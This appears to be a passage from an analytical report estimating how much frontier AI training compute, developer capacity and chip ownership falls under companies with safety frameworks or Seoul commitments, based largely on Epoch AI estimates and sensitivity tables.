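Grok 3 was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4, which Epoch AI still listed as the largest known run in mid-2026, used about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4. The three runs above 10^26 FLOP account for two thirds of the compute in all 25 models. The other 22 total 5.8 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly more than Grok 4 alone.

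The figures at the top of the table therefore matter most, and they are not very solid. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. Epoch AI based this on what is known about Grok 3 and on assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up, relying largely on statements from xAI that it describes as often vague. The estimated chip-hours are eight times those of Llama 3.1 405B, but the estimated operations are thirteen times as many. Doing that many operations in those chip-hours with 16-bit arithmetic would require a utilisation of 57%, more than Epoch AI considers typical. xAI could have used faster 8-bit arithmetic for part of the run. If it didn't, a utilisation of 30% to 50% would put Grok 4 between 2.6 and 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Transformer mentions suggestions that xAI had completed a run of 10^27 FLOP, but calls them dubious.

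The two large Grok runs may also overlap. The database includes a base model's compute in the total for any model built on it. If xAI built Grok 4 on Grok 3's base model, adding the two figures counts most of Grok 3's compute twice.

The entry for GPT-4.5 is probably too low. Epoch AI seems to have inferred it from benchmark scores, but later wrote that the model probably cost slightly less to train than Grok 4, and used $200 million as an illustrative figure for the model's main training phase. At Grok 4's cost per operation, $200 million would buy about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and a budget just below Grok 4's would buy perhaps 4 × 10^26. The table's figure is a third to a sixth of these amounts.

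The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is even less certain. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic probably used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train it, based mainly on the model's place in Anthropic's lineup and the scale of competing models.

### From runs to a share

The next table adds up all 25 models by developer. The last column gives the rules under which each developer counted as committed in late 2026.

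| Developer | Models | Compute (10^25 FLOP) | Part of total | Committed under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 3 | 99.0 | 59% | All three rules |
| Anthropic | 5 | 28.6 | 17% | All three rules |
| OpenAI | 4 | 14.5 | 9% | All three rules |
| Google | 2 | 6.6 | 4% | All three rules |
| Z.ai | 2 | 4.8 | 3% | Signature and broad rules |
| Meta | 1 | 3.8 | 2% | All three rules |
| Mistral AI | 2 | 3.2 | 2% | Signature and broad rules |
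| ByteDance | 1 | 2.5 | 1% | Broad rule |
| Inflection AI | 2 | 2.0 | 1% | Signature and broad rules |
| Nvidia | 1 | 1.8 | 1% | All three rules |
| Huawei | 1 | 1.1 | 1% | Broad rule |
| Aramco | 1 | 1.1 | 1% | None |
| Total | 25 | 169.0 | | |

Under the framework rule, the top line of the formula contains xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia:

(99.0 + 28.6 + 14.5 + 6.6 + 3.8 + 1.8) ÷ 169.0 = 154.3 ÷ 169.0 ≈ 91%

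The signature rule adds Z.ai, Mistral and Inflection, which raises the share to 97%. The broad rule also adds ByteDance and Huawei, which raises it to 99%. The only developer still excluded is the Saudi oil company Aramco, which trained a model just above the cut-off. Most Chinese training runs with a public estimate fall below 10^25 FLOP, so Chinese developers account for only 5% of the total.

The doubtful estimates affect these results only moderately. xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI all have frameworks, so an error in one of their runs changes the numerator and denominator together. If xAI's total is as low as possible, with Grok 4 at 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP and Grok 3 included in that figure, the framework rule gives 85%. At the other extreme, with Grok 4 at 10^27 FLOP and GPT-4.5 at 4 × 10^26, it gives 94%. Larger errors in the estimates for developers without frameworks would matter more. If each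 of them had used three times its estimate, the share would be 78%.

The cut-off also affects the result. A high one tends to raise the covered share because the uncommitted developers with known runs have all trained smaller models. Above 10^26 FLOP the list contains only Grok 3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, and the share is 100% under every rule. But this describes only two companies, or one if Anthropic's run was below 10^26. A cut-off that moves with the frontier would be less arbitrary. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts a model as near the frontier if it used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. With Grok 4 as the largest, this cut-off adds GPT-4.5 to the list and the share is still 100%.

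### How much depends on xAI

xAI accounts for 59% of the known compute, so its status largely decides the result. The doubt about it is a real one under the framework rule. Since even Grok 4 came out before xAI's final framework, a count that judges developers on the day of release treats all three Grok models as uncommitted. Under the signature rule, treating xAI as uncommitted is only a test of sensitivity.

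The next table recalculates the share with s = 0 for xAI and everything else unchanged. The ranges come from the high and low estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 given above, with Grok 3 counted either separately or as part of Grok 4. They do not account for errors in the other models' compute estimates or for models missing from the list. The last two columns count models instead of adding up compute.

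| Rule | Compute, xAI committed | Compute, xAI uncommitted | Models, xAI committed | Models, xAI uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | 91% (85–94%) | 33% (25–67%) | 64% | 52% |
| Signature | 97% (95–98%) | 39% (30–75%) | 88% | 76% |
| Broad | 99% (99–100%) | 41% (31–77%) | 96% | 84% |

Changing xAI's status alone thus lowers the framework share from 91% to 33%, or from 100% to 14% above the higher cut-off of 10^26 FLOP. Judging every developer, not only xAI, by whether it had a framework on the day of release gives 23% at the lower cut-off, because Google, Meta and OpenAI also released large models before they had frameworks.

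Excluding xAI entirely also removes its compute from the total, and the framework share of the remaining 22 models is 79%. This is probably the best single figure for how widely the other developers on the list have adopted frameworks, because it doesn't depend on what xAI did.

xAI affects the result much less when we count models instead of summing compute. It has three of the 25 models, so its status moves the result by 12 percentage points under each rule, rather than 58 or 59. But a count gives Aramco's model the same weight as Grok 4, which took about 45 times as much compute. The count therefore measures how common commitments are among developers of large models, and is a poor measure of who holds the compute.

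A count has the practical advantage that it only requires knowing whether a model passed the cut-off. It can therefore include the eight models that Epoch AI believes are above 10^25 FLOP but has no figure for. They are GPT-4.1, o1, o3 and the video model Sora from OpenAI, and Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the video models Veo 2 and Veo 3 from Google. With them, the framework rule covers 24 of 33 models, or 73%. This may include some double counting, since o1 and o3 probably share a base model with another entry.

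### What the known runs leave out

All eight models without a compute figure belong to companies with frameworks. Leaving them out of the sum makes the covered share slightly too low and xAI's portion much too high. Google's portion is understated the most. Its known runs total only 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about a seventh of Grok 3's compute, and date from 2023 and early 2024.

The gap has grown since mid-2025. The calculation omits OpenAI's GPT-5 and every model released in 2026. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and about 80 in its aggressive one. The calculation includes three such models. If the projection was roughly right, the calculation is missing most of the runs that should determine the share in 2026.

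Most of the missing compute probably belongs to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If each of them has since completed one further run of Grok 4's size, the framework share rises from 91% to 95%, and the share with xAI counted as uncommitted rises from 33% to 64%. Counting xAI as uncommitted then lowers the share by 31 percentage points, about half as much as before. The estimate may therefore depend so heavily on xAI partly because xAI disclosed more than its rivals about the hardware behind its models.

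Reinforcement learning after the main training phase is another weak point. Until late 2024 it made little difference, because developers typically spent about a hundred times as much compute on the main phase as on everything after it. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale up reinforcement learning tenfold every four months. At that pace, reinforcement learning would go from one hundredth of the main phase's compute to matching it in eight months, although Epoch AI did not expect such growth to last much more than a year. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said Grok 4 used ten times as much compute for this stage as Grok 3. Few other developers have been so specific, and the database lists fine-tuning compute separately for only 7% of its models.

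Even with good data, reinforcement learning would be hard to compare with the rest of training, because the model spends much of its time generating answers, which uses the chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume utilisation of 5% to 20% for this stage, against 15% to 35% for the main phase on the H800 chips used in China. A developer that divided its chip time equally between the two would therefore record far fewer operations for reinforcement learning. The missing operations probably bias the share downward a little, because the best-funded developers have frameworks and are likely to do the most reinforcement learning. They may also inflate xAI's portion, since the Grok 4 estimate allows for a scale-up that the database may have missed elsewhere.

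Unreleased models are harder to judge because, as Rahman and colleagues point out, laboratories may train large models without announcing them, and nobody knows how many have. Very large secret runs before mid-2025 seem unlikely because too few chips were available. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs (AI chips) at the start of 2025. A run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied about half of them for three months. Josh You thought this "would be pretty irresponsible" and did not expect a main training phase of that size until 2027.

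The large developers have since added a lot of capacity, so this argument now rules out little. If most of the hidden runs are theirs, the true share is higher than the calculated share. But a well-funded start-up that trains models for years without releasing any would not appear in the data, and the newer American laboratories have no frameworks. One hidden run of Grok 4's size by an uncommitted developer would lower the framework share from 91% to 70%.

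The cut-off also biases the share upward, because it removes smaller runs, which uncommitted developers are more likely to have made. Epoch AI also lists 22 models that it believes are below 10^25 FLOP but can't confidently exclude. If each of them had used 10^25 FLOP and came from a developer without a framework, the share would be 81%. That is an extreme assumption, since some of them could well come from developers with frameworks.

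Counting only final training runs shifts the estimate in the opposite direction. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier can learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip many of the experiments, though their evidence from three companies is inconclusive. If they are right, counting only final runs overstates the followers' share of compute, and several of the followers on this list have no framework.

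## Estimating the share from the capacity developers use

Developers of closed models can keep the size of a training run secret, but outsiders can learn much about their data centres, electricity use and cloud bills from filings, satellite images and the press. In September 2026, Epoch AI used such evidence to estimate how much computing capacity five American developers were using at the end of 2025. The estimates include capacity used for research, training and inference.

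| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Part of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |
| Total | 6,127,000 | | |

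This ranking differs greatly from the one based on individual training runs. xAI accounted for 59% of the compute in known runs but has only 10% of the capacity in this estimate, while Google's share rises from 4% to 26%. This supports the suspicion that xAI dominated the earlier count mainly because its rivals disclosed so little.

Epoch AI calculates the intervals by giving each uncertain input a range of plausible values, drawing from these ranges many times and recording the spread of the results. The intervals are therefore only as reliable as the ranges, some of which are guesses.

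### OpenAI's capacity from its electricity use

Only one of the five, OpenAI, has disclosed its capacity over time. It reported 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converts this figure into chips.

The 1.9 gigawatts could cover computing equipment alone or whole data centres, which also need power for cooling. If it covers whole data centres, it corresponds to fewer chips. Epoch AI gives a 90% probability to its covering computing equipment alone. The other reading would leave OpenAI with just over one million H100e, which seems too few. After small allowances for rounding and for errors in OpenAI's number, Epoch AI estimates 1,950 megawatts, with a range from 1,441 to 2,291.

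The number of H100e per megawatt depends on the age of the chips, because newer ones do more work per watt. OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips on multi-year contracts. Epoch AI therefore assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year resembled what Nvidia was selling half a quarter to two quarters earlier, to allow for installation. An H100 draws about 1,453 watts, including its share of the power used by surrounding equipment. A GB200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e.

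Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025 is 1.48 chips of the H100's generation for each Blackwell chip. Together these draw 1.48 × 1,453 + 2,090, or about 4,240 watts, and count as 1.48 + 2.53, or 4.01 H100e. That is about 945 H100e per megawatt, so

1,950 MW × 945 H100e per MW ≈ 1.84 million H100e

Epoch AI's median is about 5% lower, at 1.74 million, probably because its full model also includes OpenAI's older, less efficient A100s. A longer installation delay would mean fewer Blackwells in the fleet. Uncertainty about the delay alone could lower the result by 17% or raise it by 16%.

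OpenAI's cloud spending provides a check on the estimate based on power. The company reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates from these totals how fast OpenAI was spending at the end of 2025, then divides that rate by the hourly price of a chip. This gives 1.64 million H100e, with an interval from 1.14 to 2.41 million. The agreement between the two methods is reassuring because they use different evidence. For the end of 2024, however, the spending method gives about a third more than the power method.

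Both methods probably leave out the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. Including them could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25%, according to Epoch AI's September methodology, while Epoch AI's May article gave an upper bound of 50%. OpenAI did not pay for these chips. It received only 20% of the revenue from them until April 2026 and has received none since.

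Anthropic, by contrast, pays for the chips on which Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer its Claude models and books all the revenue, so Epoch AI includes them. They made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. The two companies' figures are therefore not quite comparable. Excluding such chips from both figures seems better for measuring training compute, because a developer may not be able to move them from serving customers to research. This would lower Anthropic's estimate by about 120,000 H100e.

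### Google DeepMind's part of a larger fleet

The capacity Google DeepMind uses is hard to estimate because Google uses its chips for so many other things. Epoch AI starts with everything Google owned at the end of 2025, about 1.23 million H100e of Nvidia chips and 3.73 million of TPUs, Google's own design, for a total of about 4.98 million. Many of these chips had only just arrived, and Epoch AI estimates that 69% were running, which leaves 3.42 million.

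Google's chief financial officer has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. DeepMind has a part of both halves, since the cloud half includes businesses' use of its Gemini models. Epoch AI assigns DeepMind 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half:

0.50 × 35% + 0.50 × 57% = 46%

3.42 million × 46% ≈ 1.57 million H100e

Epoch AI's median is 1.58 million. The 35% and 57% figures matter most and have the least evidence behind them. Their plausible ranges are 20% to 61% and 40% to 81%, and Epoch AI says both involve significant guesswork.

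Some indirect evidence supports them. Google probably sold less AI to businesses than Anthropic or OpenAI did, and Anthropic's inference for all its customers likely took less than one million H100e. Gemini's business customers are therefore unlikely to have needed more than half of a cloud fleet of 1.6 to 2 million H100e.

The evidence on the internal half comes from Alphabet, Google's parent company, which reported $16.8 billion in 2025 for an expense category that is mainly shared AI research. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development that year, including staff, and used roughly 900,000 H100e for it. Google pays less per unit of computing because it designs its own chips and does not pay a cloud company's profit margin, so DeepMind could have used around one million H100e for research alone, more than half of the internal fleet.

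SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, estimated that DeepMind's training took about 40% of Google's compute. Epoch AI notes that this is hard to reconcile with the even split between cloud and internal use, because training and Gemini's consumer products together would leave little for search, advertising and everything else. If SemiAnalysis is right, DeepMind's true figure is probably in the upper part of the interval.

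### Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI

The estimate for Anthropic relies on an OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. About half of that power probably went to Trainium2, an Amazon chip that does less work per watt than Nvidia's latest. Epoch AI therefore uses a lower conversion rate, about 865 H100e per megawatt, and estimates Anthropic's capacity at 1.19 million H100e. OpenAI had an interest in understating its rival's capacity, but Amazon's data centres give the figure some independent support. One campus in Indiana held about 470,000 H100e of Trainium2 chips for Anthropic, and a site in Mississippi with another 200,000 H100e probably served it too. Anthropic also rented Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere.

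Anthropic's spending fits the memo's power figures less well. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI, although the memo put its power at about three quarters of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's capacity may have grown mostly late in the year. Sacra's *Anthropic* summarises prospectus figures that support this, with $4.4 billion of compute and infrastructure expense in the first nine months of 2025. If that figure is comparable with the $6.8 billion, Anthropic spent about $2.4 billion in the last quarter, compared with an average of $1.5 billion in the three before it. This late growth would explain part of the gap, and cheaper chips may explain more.

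For Meta, Epoch AI follows much the same steps as for Google. Meta owned about 2.31 million H100e, of which 1.72 million were running. Epoch AI assigns 52% of these to Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division, and adds about 90,000 that Meta may have rented. Most of the other 48% ran recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram. Epoch AI calls the 52% estimate "pretty rough", and it is based partly on estimates by SemiAnalysis and on industry analysts' remarks in a podcast. The true share could be anywhere from 33% to 81%.

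SpaceXAI's figure is the most certain because nearly all its chips were in two data centres near Memphis, Colossus 1 and 2, which SpaceX has described in public filings. Epoch AI's methodology gives a median of 635,000 H100e and its announcement gives 615,000, but the difference is too small to affect the results here. The methodology also assigns a one-in-three chance that part of a further cluster was already running.

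### The share among the five developers

By December 2025 all five developers had published a framework and signed the Seoul commitments, either directly or through their parent company. Among themselves they are therefore fully covered under every rule:

6.13 ÷ 6.13 = 100%

This result partly reflects which companies Epoch AI studied. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) says the project started with the largest American developers because its researchers know that industry better, and that it would in principle include the leading Chinese laboratories. It also says these five probably had the most capacity of any AI developers in 2025 and 2026. If so, no single missing developer had much more capacity than SpaceXAI, but several smaller ones could together have a substantial amount.

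Missing developers without safety commitments would lower the share to 90% if they had 0.68 million H100e between them, slightly more than SpaceXAI had. The share would fall to 80% if they had 1.5 million, and to 50% if they had 6.1 million, as much as all five developers together.

The result also depends much less on xAI than the framework share of known training runs did. Counting SpaceXAI as uncommitted lowered that share from 91% to 33%, but here the share would still be 90%. Even OpenAI, the largest of the five developers, accounts for only 28 percentage points of it.

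### The share of the world's AI chips

The total of 6.1 million is the sum of the five medians. Four of the five intervals extend further above the median than below it, so the most likely total is a little higher, perhaps 6.2 million. If the errors in the five estimates were independent, the total would probably lie between about 5.2 and 7.5 million. Adding all the low ends and all the high ends gives a range of 4.3 to 8.8 million, but the total would reach either end only if all five estimates were badly wrong in the same direction. The right range is probably closer to the narrower one, though somewhat wider, because some assumptions, such as the installation delay, affect several estimates at once.

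The size of the world's fleet is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. According to its *AI Chip Sales*, the estimate covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei that were ready for installation but not necessarily running. It doesn't subtract retired chips, but these would make little difference because most of the stock is new.

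If chips take one quarter to install, those running at the end of 2025 were roughly those sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e. If they take two quarters, the figure is about 12 million. Few companies publish their installation times. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, reported about three months in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year. But overheating delayed many installations of Nvidia's GB200 early that year.

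The five developers' portion of the world's operating AI chips is then

6.13 ÷ 16 ≈ 38%, or 6.13 ÷ 12 ≈ 51%

With the range of 5.2 to 7.5 million for the total, the first figure could be anywhere from 32% to 47%.

The 51% is somewhat too high, because a longer delay would also reduce the number of chips the five developers had running. With a two-quarter delay, only about 55% of Google's chips and 62% of Meta's would have been in operation. That lowers the estimates to about 1.26 million for DeepMind and 0.84 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs, the total to 5.6 million, and the share to 47%. OpenAI's figure would also fall, since it would have had fewer Blackwells. The lower share agrees with Epoch AI's conclusion that the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

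A smaller problem makes the 38% too low. Epoch AI's world total dates from May 2026, when it estimated that Google had about four million H100e running, allowing for a one-quarter delay. Its September model puts the number at 3.4 million. Using the earlier figure for Google would raise the 38% to 40%.

### What the other chips do

The estimates of 100% and about 40% differ only in the denominator. In the 40% estimate, any chip that the five developers do not use counts as uncommitted, whatever it is used for.

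About ten million H100e fall into that remainder. Google and Meta own up to 2.7 million of them, which they use for recommender systems and other products. Google also rents some to cloud customers, including Anthropic, so the total for the five developers already includes some of these chips. Epoch AI does not fully break down the rest, but it thinks likely uses include language models from smaller developers, services that run open-weight models, and models for images, audio, biology and robotics.

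Some of this compute belongs to companies that do have frameworks. Microsoft and Amazon both develop large models, and Epoch AI says it knows little about the scale of their efforts. Whatever they use for frontier training should count as covered, so 38% is too low as a share of the world's chips and much too low as a share of frontier developers' capacity. The true covered share of that capacity must lie between the two estimates, probably much closer to 100%.

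The lower figure is still useful, because access to chips can shift quickly between developers. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, from SpaceX. A transfer between two committed developers doesn't change the covered share. But Epoch AI also reports that SpaceX is renting capacity to Reflection AI, a start-up with no framework, for $150 million a month. At the price Google is paying SpaceX for similar access, that would rent about 46,000 H100e, less than 1% of what the five developers had in December 2025. A better-funded newcomer could rent more if a cloud company had chips to spare.

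Such spare capacity may become scarcer. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's roughly tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together held 20% of the world's compute and their compute kept growing a third faster than the total, they would hold about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. The estimated share would then depend less and less on which of the two denominators is used.

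Anthropic has grown particularly fast since December. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports from the prospectus that the company spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, and Sacra gives $9.9 billion for the third. Some of the increase reflects higher prices, since Anthropic bought about $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The December ranking is therefore probably out of date, though changes in rank among the five would not affect the covered share.

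### From capacity to training

Capacity is a good proxy for training compute only if developers use similar fractions of their chips for training. All five developers have safety commitments, so the share is 100% whatever those fractions are. The fractions would affect the share if the count included a developer without commitments.

OpenAI is the best-documented case. Nearly three quarters of its compute spending in 2024 went to research and development, compared with roughly half in 2025. Epoch AI derived the 2024 figure from press reports of $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research, which was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI had spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed that "several" meant two, so it doubled the $1 billion and added the training cost to get $5 billion for research and development. The reports drew on documents that OpenAI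 showed to investors in September 2024, so part of the year was still a projection.

The other large developers seem broadly similar. Most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and training, according to Epoch AI, and one million H100e for research at DeepMind would be a little over 60% of its total. There is no comparable figure for Meta or SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI may well have used a larger fraction for research, since it had far fewer customers than OpenAI. If it used 90% and the other four used 50%, its share of the five developers' research compute would be 17% rather than 10%. The covered share would then be 83% if SpaceXAI is treated as uncommitted.

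Final training runs are a much smaller part of the total. Denain and Wu estimated 9.6% for OpenAI, 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai by comparing each company's research compute spending with the estimated cost of the models it released. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed research compute budgets of $141 million and $216 million, respectively, when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Because a company pays for training before it releases the model, Denain and Wu matched each period of spending to the models released one quarter later. For MiniMax, they compared spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models released in 2025.

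They converted the training compute of each model into dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The 3,600 converts seconds into hours. For example, at 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, a run of 10^25 FLOP on the H800 would take about 11 million chip-hours and cost $22 million. The H800 is the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. Denain and Wu varied the price from $1.50 to $3 and repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values. Each time, they applied the same price and utilisation to every model because they reasoned that these depend more on the market and the period than on the model.

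For OpenAI's most expensive run, GPT-4.5, Epoch AI worked from the hardware instead, assuming 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. These wide ranges make the 9.6% very uncertain. The Chinese figures also have problems. Z.ai's budget covers only the computing services it bought from others, so its research spending was higher and final runs took less than 12.3% of it. For reinforcement learning, the main text of Denain and Wu's article gives a utilisation of 5% to 20%, but its appendix gives 1% to 10%, and the lower utilisation would make the same training cost more.

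The proportion also changes from year to year. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, although the final training run for GPT-5 probably used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5. A developer can therefore have more research compute but use less to train its flagship model.

If OpenAI's fractions applied to all five developers, final runs would occupy about 300,000 H100e, less than 2% of the world's operating AI chips. A small portion of the remaining capacity could therefore support a large training run.

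The next table shows how much these differences could matter. It adds a hypothetical group of uncommitted developers with one million H100e to the five committed ones. The middle columns give the percentage of capacity that each group uses for the kind of training in question. For example, the 4.8% assumes that half of capacity goes to research and applies OpenAI's figure of 9.6% to that half.

| Case | Committed | Uncommitted | Covered share |
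|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups use the same fraction for research | 50% | 50% | 86% |
| Uncommitted developers serve fewer users | 50% | 80% | 79% |
| Uncommitted developers serve more users | 50% | 30% | 91% |
| Final runs only, with MiniMax's ratio for the uncommitted | 4.8% | 11.3% | 72% |
| The same, and they also serve fewer users | 4.8% | 18.1% | 62% |

Plausible differences move the share by five to seven percentage points when the comparison covers all research compute, and can move it by much more when it covers only final runs. However, the two lowest figures depend on MiniMax's ratio, which may be unusual. Using Z.ai's ratio instead raises the 72% to 83%.

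Developers without safety commitments may well use a larger fraction of their capacity for training. Many of them release open weights, so other companies serve some of the users on their own chips, and they may be able to skip experiments that the leading developers have already done. An estimate based on capacity would then overstate the share of training compute held by developers with commitments. But a consumer company with hundreds of millions of users could easily use a smaller fraction for training.

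Total research compute is probably the better basis for judging voluntary limits, because a developer that stopped its final runs but continued its experiments would still be learning how to build the next model. If total research compute is the measure, equal fractions are a reasonable starting assumption, and an error of several percentage points is likely to be smaller than the uncertainty about the uncommitted developers' capacity.

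## Who controls rented and owned chips

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so a count by owner includes almost none of the compute they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Google and Meta own far more chips than their frontier laboratories use, so a count by owner overstates those laboratories' compute.

Counting by owner therefore shows how many of the potential landlords have a safety framework, whatever their tenants have promised.

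Chip owners and renters are not always easy to tell apart. Epoch AI assigns ownership informally, based on who seems to control the chips rather than on a legal test. For example, it credits all of SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre to xAI, although outside investors own part of it. Some large owners also rent chips from others. Meta rents from Google and CoreWeave, and Microsoft rents from smaller cloud companies and passes some of that capacity on to its own customers.

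### How Epoch AI assigns chips to owners

Epoch AI estimates how many chips of each type the manufacturers have sold, then divides those chips among the buyers. Nvidia's chips provide most of the world's AI computing power. Nvidia does not publish a list of buyers, but it tells investors roughly how much of its data-centre revenue comes from large cloud companies, which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Their combined share was about half for most of 2025. For the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia reported that slightly over half came from its top five customers, a group that also includes Meta.

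Analysts' estimates help divide this total. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's revenue to Microsoft and 9.3% to Meta in January 2025. Omdia, a market research firm, estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000, Google 169,000 and Oracle 125,000. Epoch AI combines the two sources and converts the result into shares of data-centre revenue, which made up about 88% of Nvidia's total. Meta's 9.5% of all revenue, for example, becomes about 11% of data-centre revenue (9.5 ÷ 0.88).

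These estimates are old for a market in which Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024, so Epoch AI compares them with the companies' capital spending (equipment and buildings). If Meta's share had stayed at 11%, Nvidia's chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending in 2025, which is implausible for a company rapidly expanding its AI work. Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%, which removes the decline. The comparison is less useful for Google and Amazon because both also spend heavily on chips they design themselves, and Amazon spends heavily on warehouses.

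Large buyers also pay less per chip. If hyperscalers make up a fraction h of the market and get a discount d, then

chips per dollar, relative to the market average = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

With h at one half and d between 5% and 10%, hyperscalers get 3% to 6% more chips than their share of revenue implies, so Epoch AI raises their chip counts to match.

Epoch AI credits all TPUs sold through 2025 to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon. For AMD, it extends Omdia's 2024 estimates, in which Meta and Microsoft bought most units of AMD's main chip model. It leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which are far fewer than Google's and Amazon's.

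### The covered share by owner

According to Epoch AI, the five hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Some earlier reports put the end-of-2025 figure at about two-thirds. The difference probably comes from an error that Epoch AI (2026) corrected in April, which had counted about one million H100e of Oracle's chips twice, under both "Oracle" and "Other".

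Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google owned five million H100e, a quarter of the total. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives rounded figures from the same data for the other hyperscalers. It also attributes about half of Amazon's compute to AMD, which is probably an error for Nvidia, since Epoch AI knows of no major AMD purchases by Amazon. The table combines these figures with Epoch AI's estimates for smaller owners and a world total of 20 million H100e. The row for other owners is the world total minus all the listed owners.

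| Owner | H100e (millions) | Part of total | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% | Yes |
| Microsoft | 3.4 | 17% | Yes |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 13% | Yes |
| Meta | 2.3 | 12% | Yes |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5% | No |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4% | No |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 0.55 | 3% | Yes |
| Chinese companies | 1.05 | 5% | No |
| Other owners | 3.35 | 17% | Mostly unknown |
| Total | 20.0 | | |

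Counting the other owners as uncommitted for now, the framework rule gives

(5.0 + 3.4 + 2.5 + 2.3 + 0.55) ÷ 20.0 = 13.75 ÷ 20.0 ≈ 69%

This figure is much higher than the five leading developers' share of about 40% because it also includes all the chips that Google and Meta use for advertising and that Amazon and Microsoft rent to any customer.

Oracle, which has neither published a framework nor signed at Seoul, is the only hyperscaler that lowers the result. The next table shows the size of this effect.

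| Treatment of Oracle | Share of all owners' chips | Share of the five hyperscalers' chips |
|---|---|---|
| Uncommitted | 69% | 93% |
| Left out of the count | 72% | 100% |
| Committed, if it published a framework | 74% | 100% |

Oracle's holdings are also among the hardest to estimate. It spent about $35 billion on capital projects in the four quarters to November 2025, half as much as Meta spent that year. Based on that spending, it would have bought about 6% of Nvidia's AI chips. Epoch AI puts the share at 7% to 8%, because Oracle leases its data centres and so can spend most of the money on equipment.

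An error in the estimate of Oracle's chips would change the covered share, but an error in how Epoch AI divides Nvidia's sales between Microsoft and Amazon would not. If Oracle owned 1.5 million H100e and the other four hyperscalers had correspondingly fewer, the share would be 66%. Epoch AI's interval for Google's TPUs runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e, but the share varies only from 68% to 70% across that range, because a change in Google's total also changes the world total.

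The remaining 3.35 million H100e is a bigger problem because there is no good breakdown of who owns it. Dozens of smaller cloud companies, such as Nebius, Nscale and Lambda, may own most of it. Some belongs to projects backed by governments outside the United States, and these projects provided about 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. Some belongs to research laboratories and companies that run their own chips, such as Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025. The remainder probably also includes chips smuggled into China, perhaps 0.3 to 1.6 million H100e. A few of the owners, such as G42 and Naver, may have frameworks. The covered share of 69% is therefore best read as the low end of a range that would reach about 86% in the very unlikely case that all the owners had frameworks.

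### Chips sold since 2025

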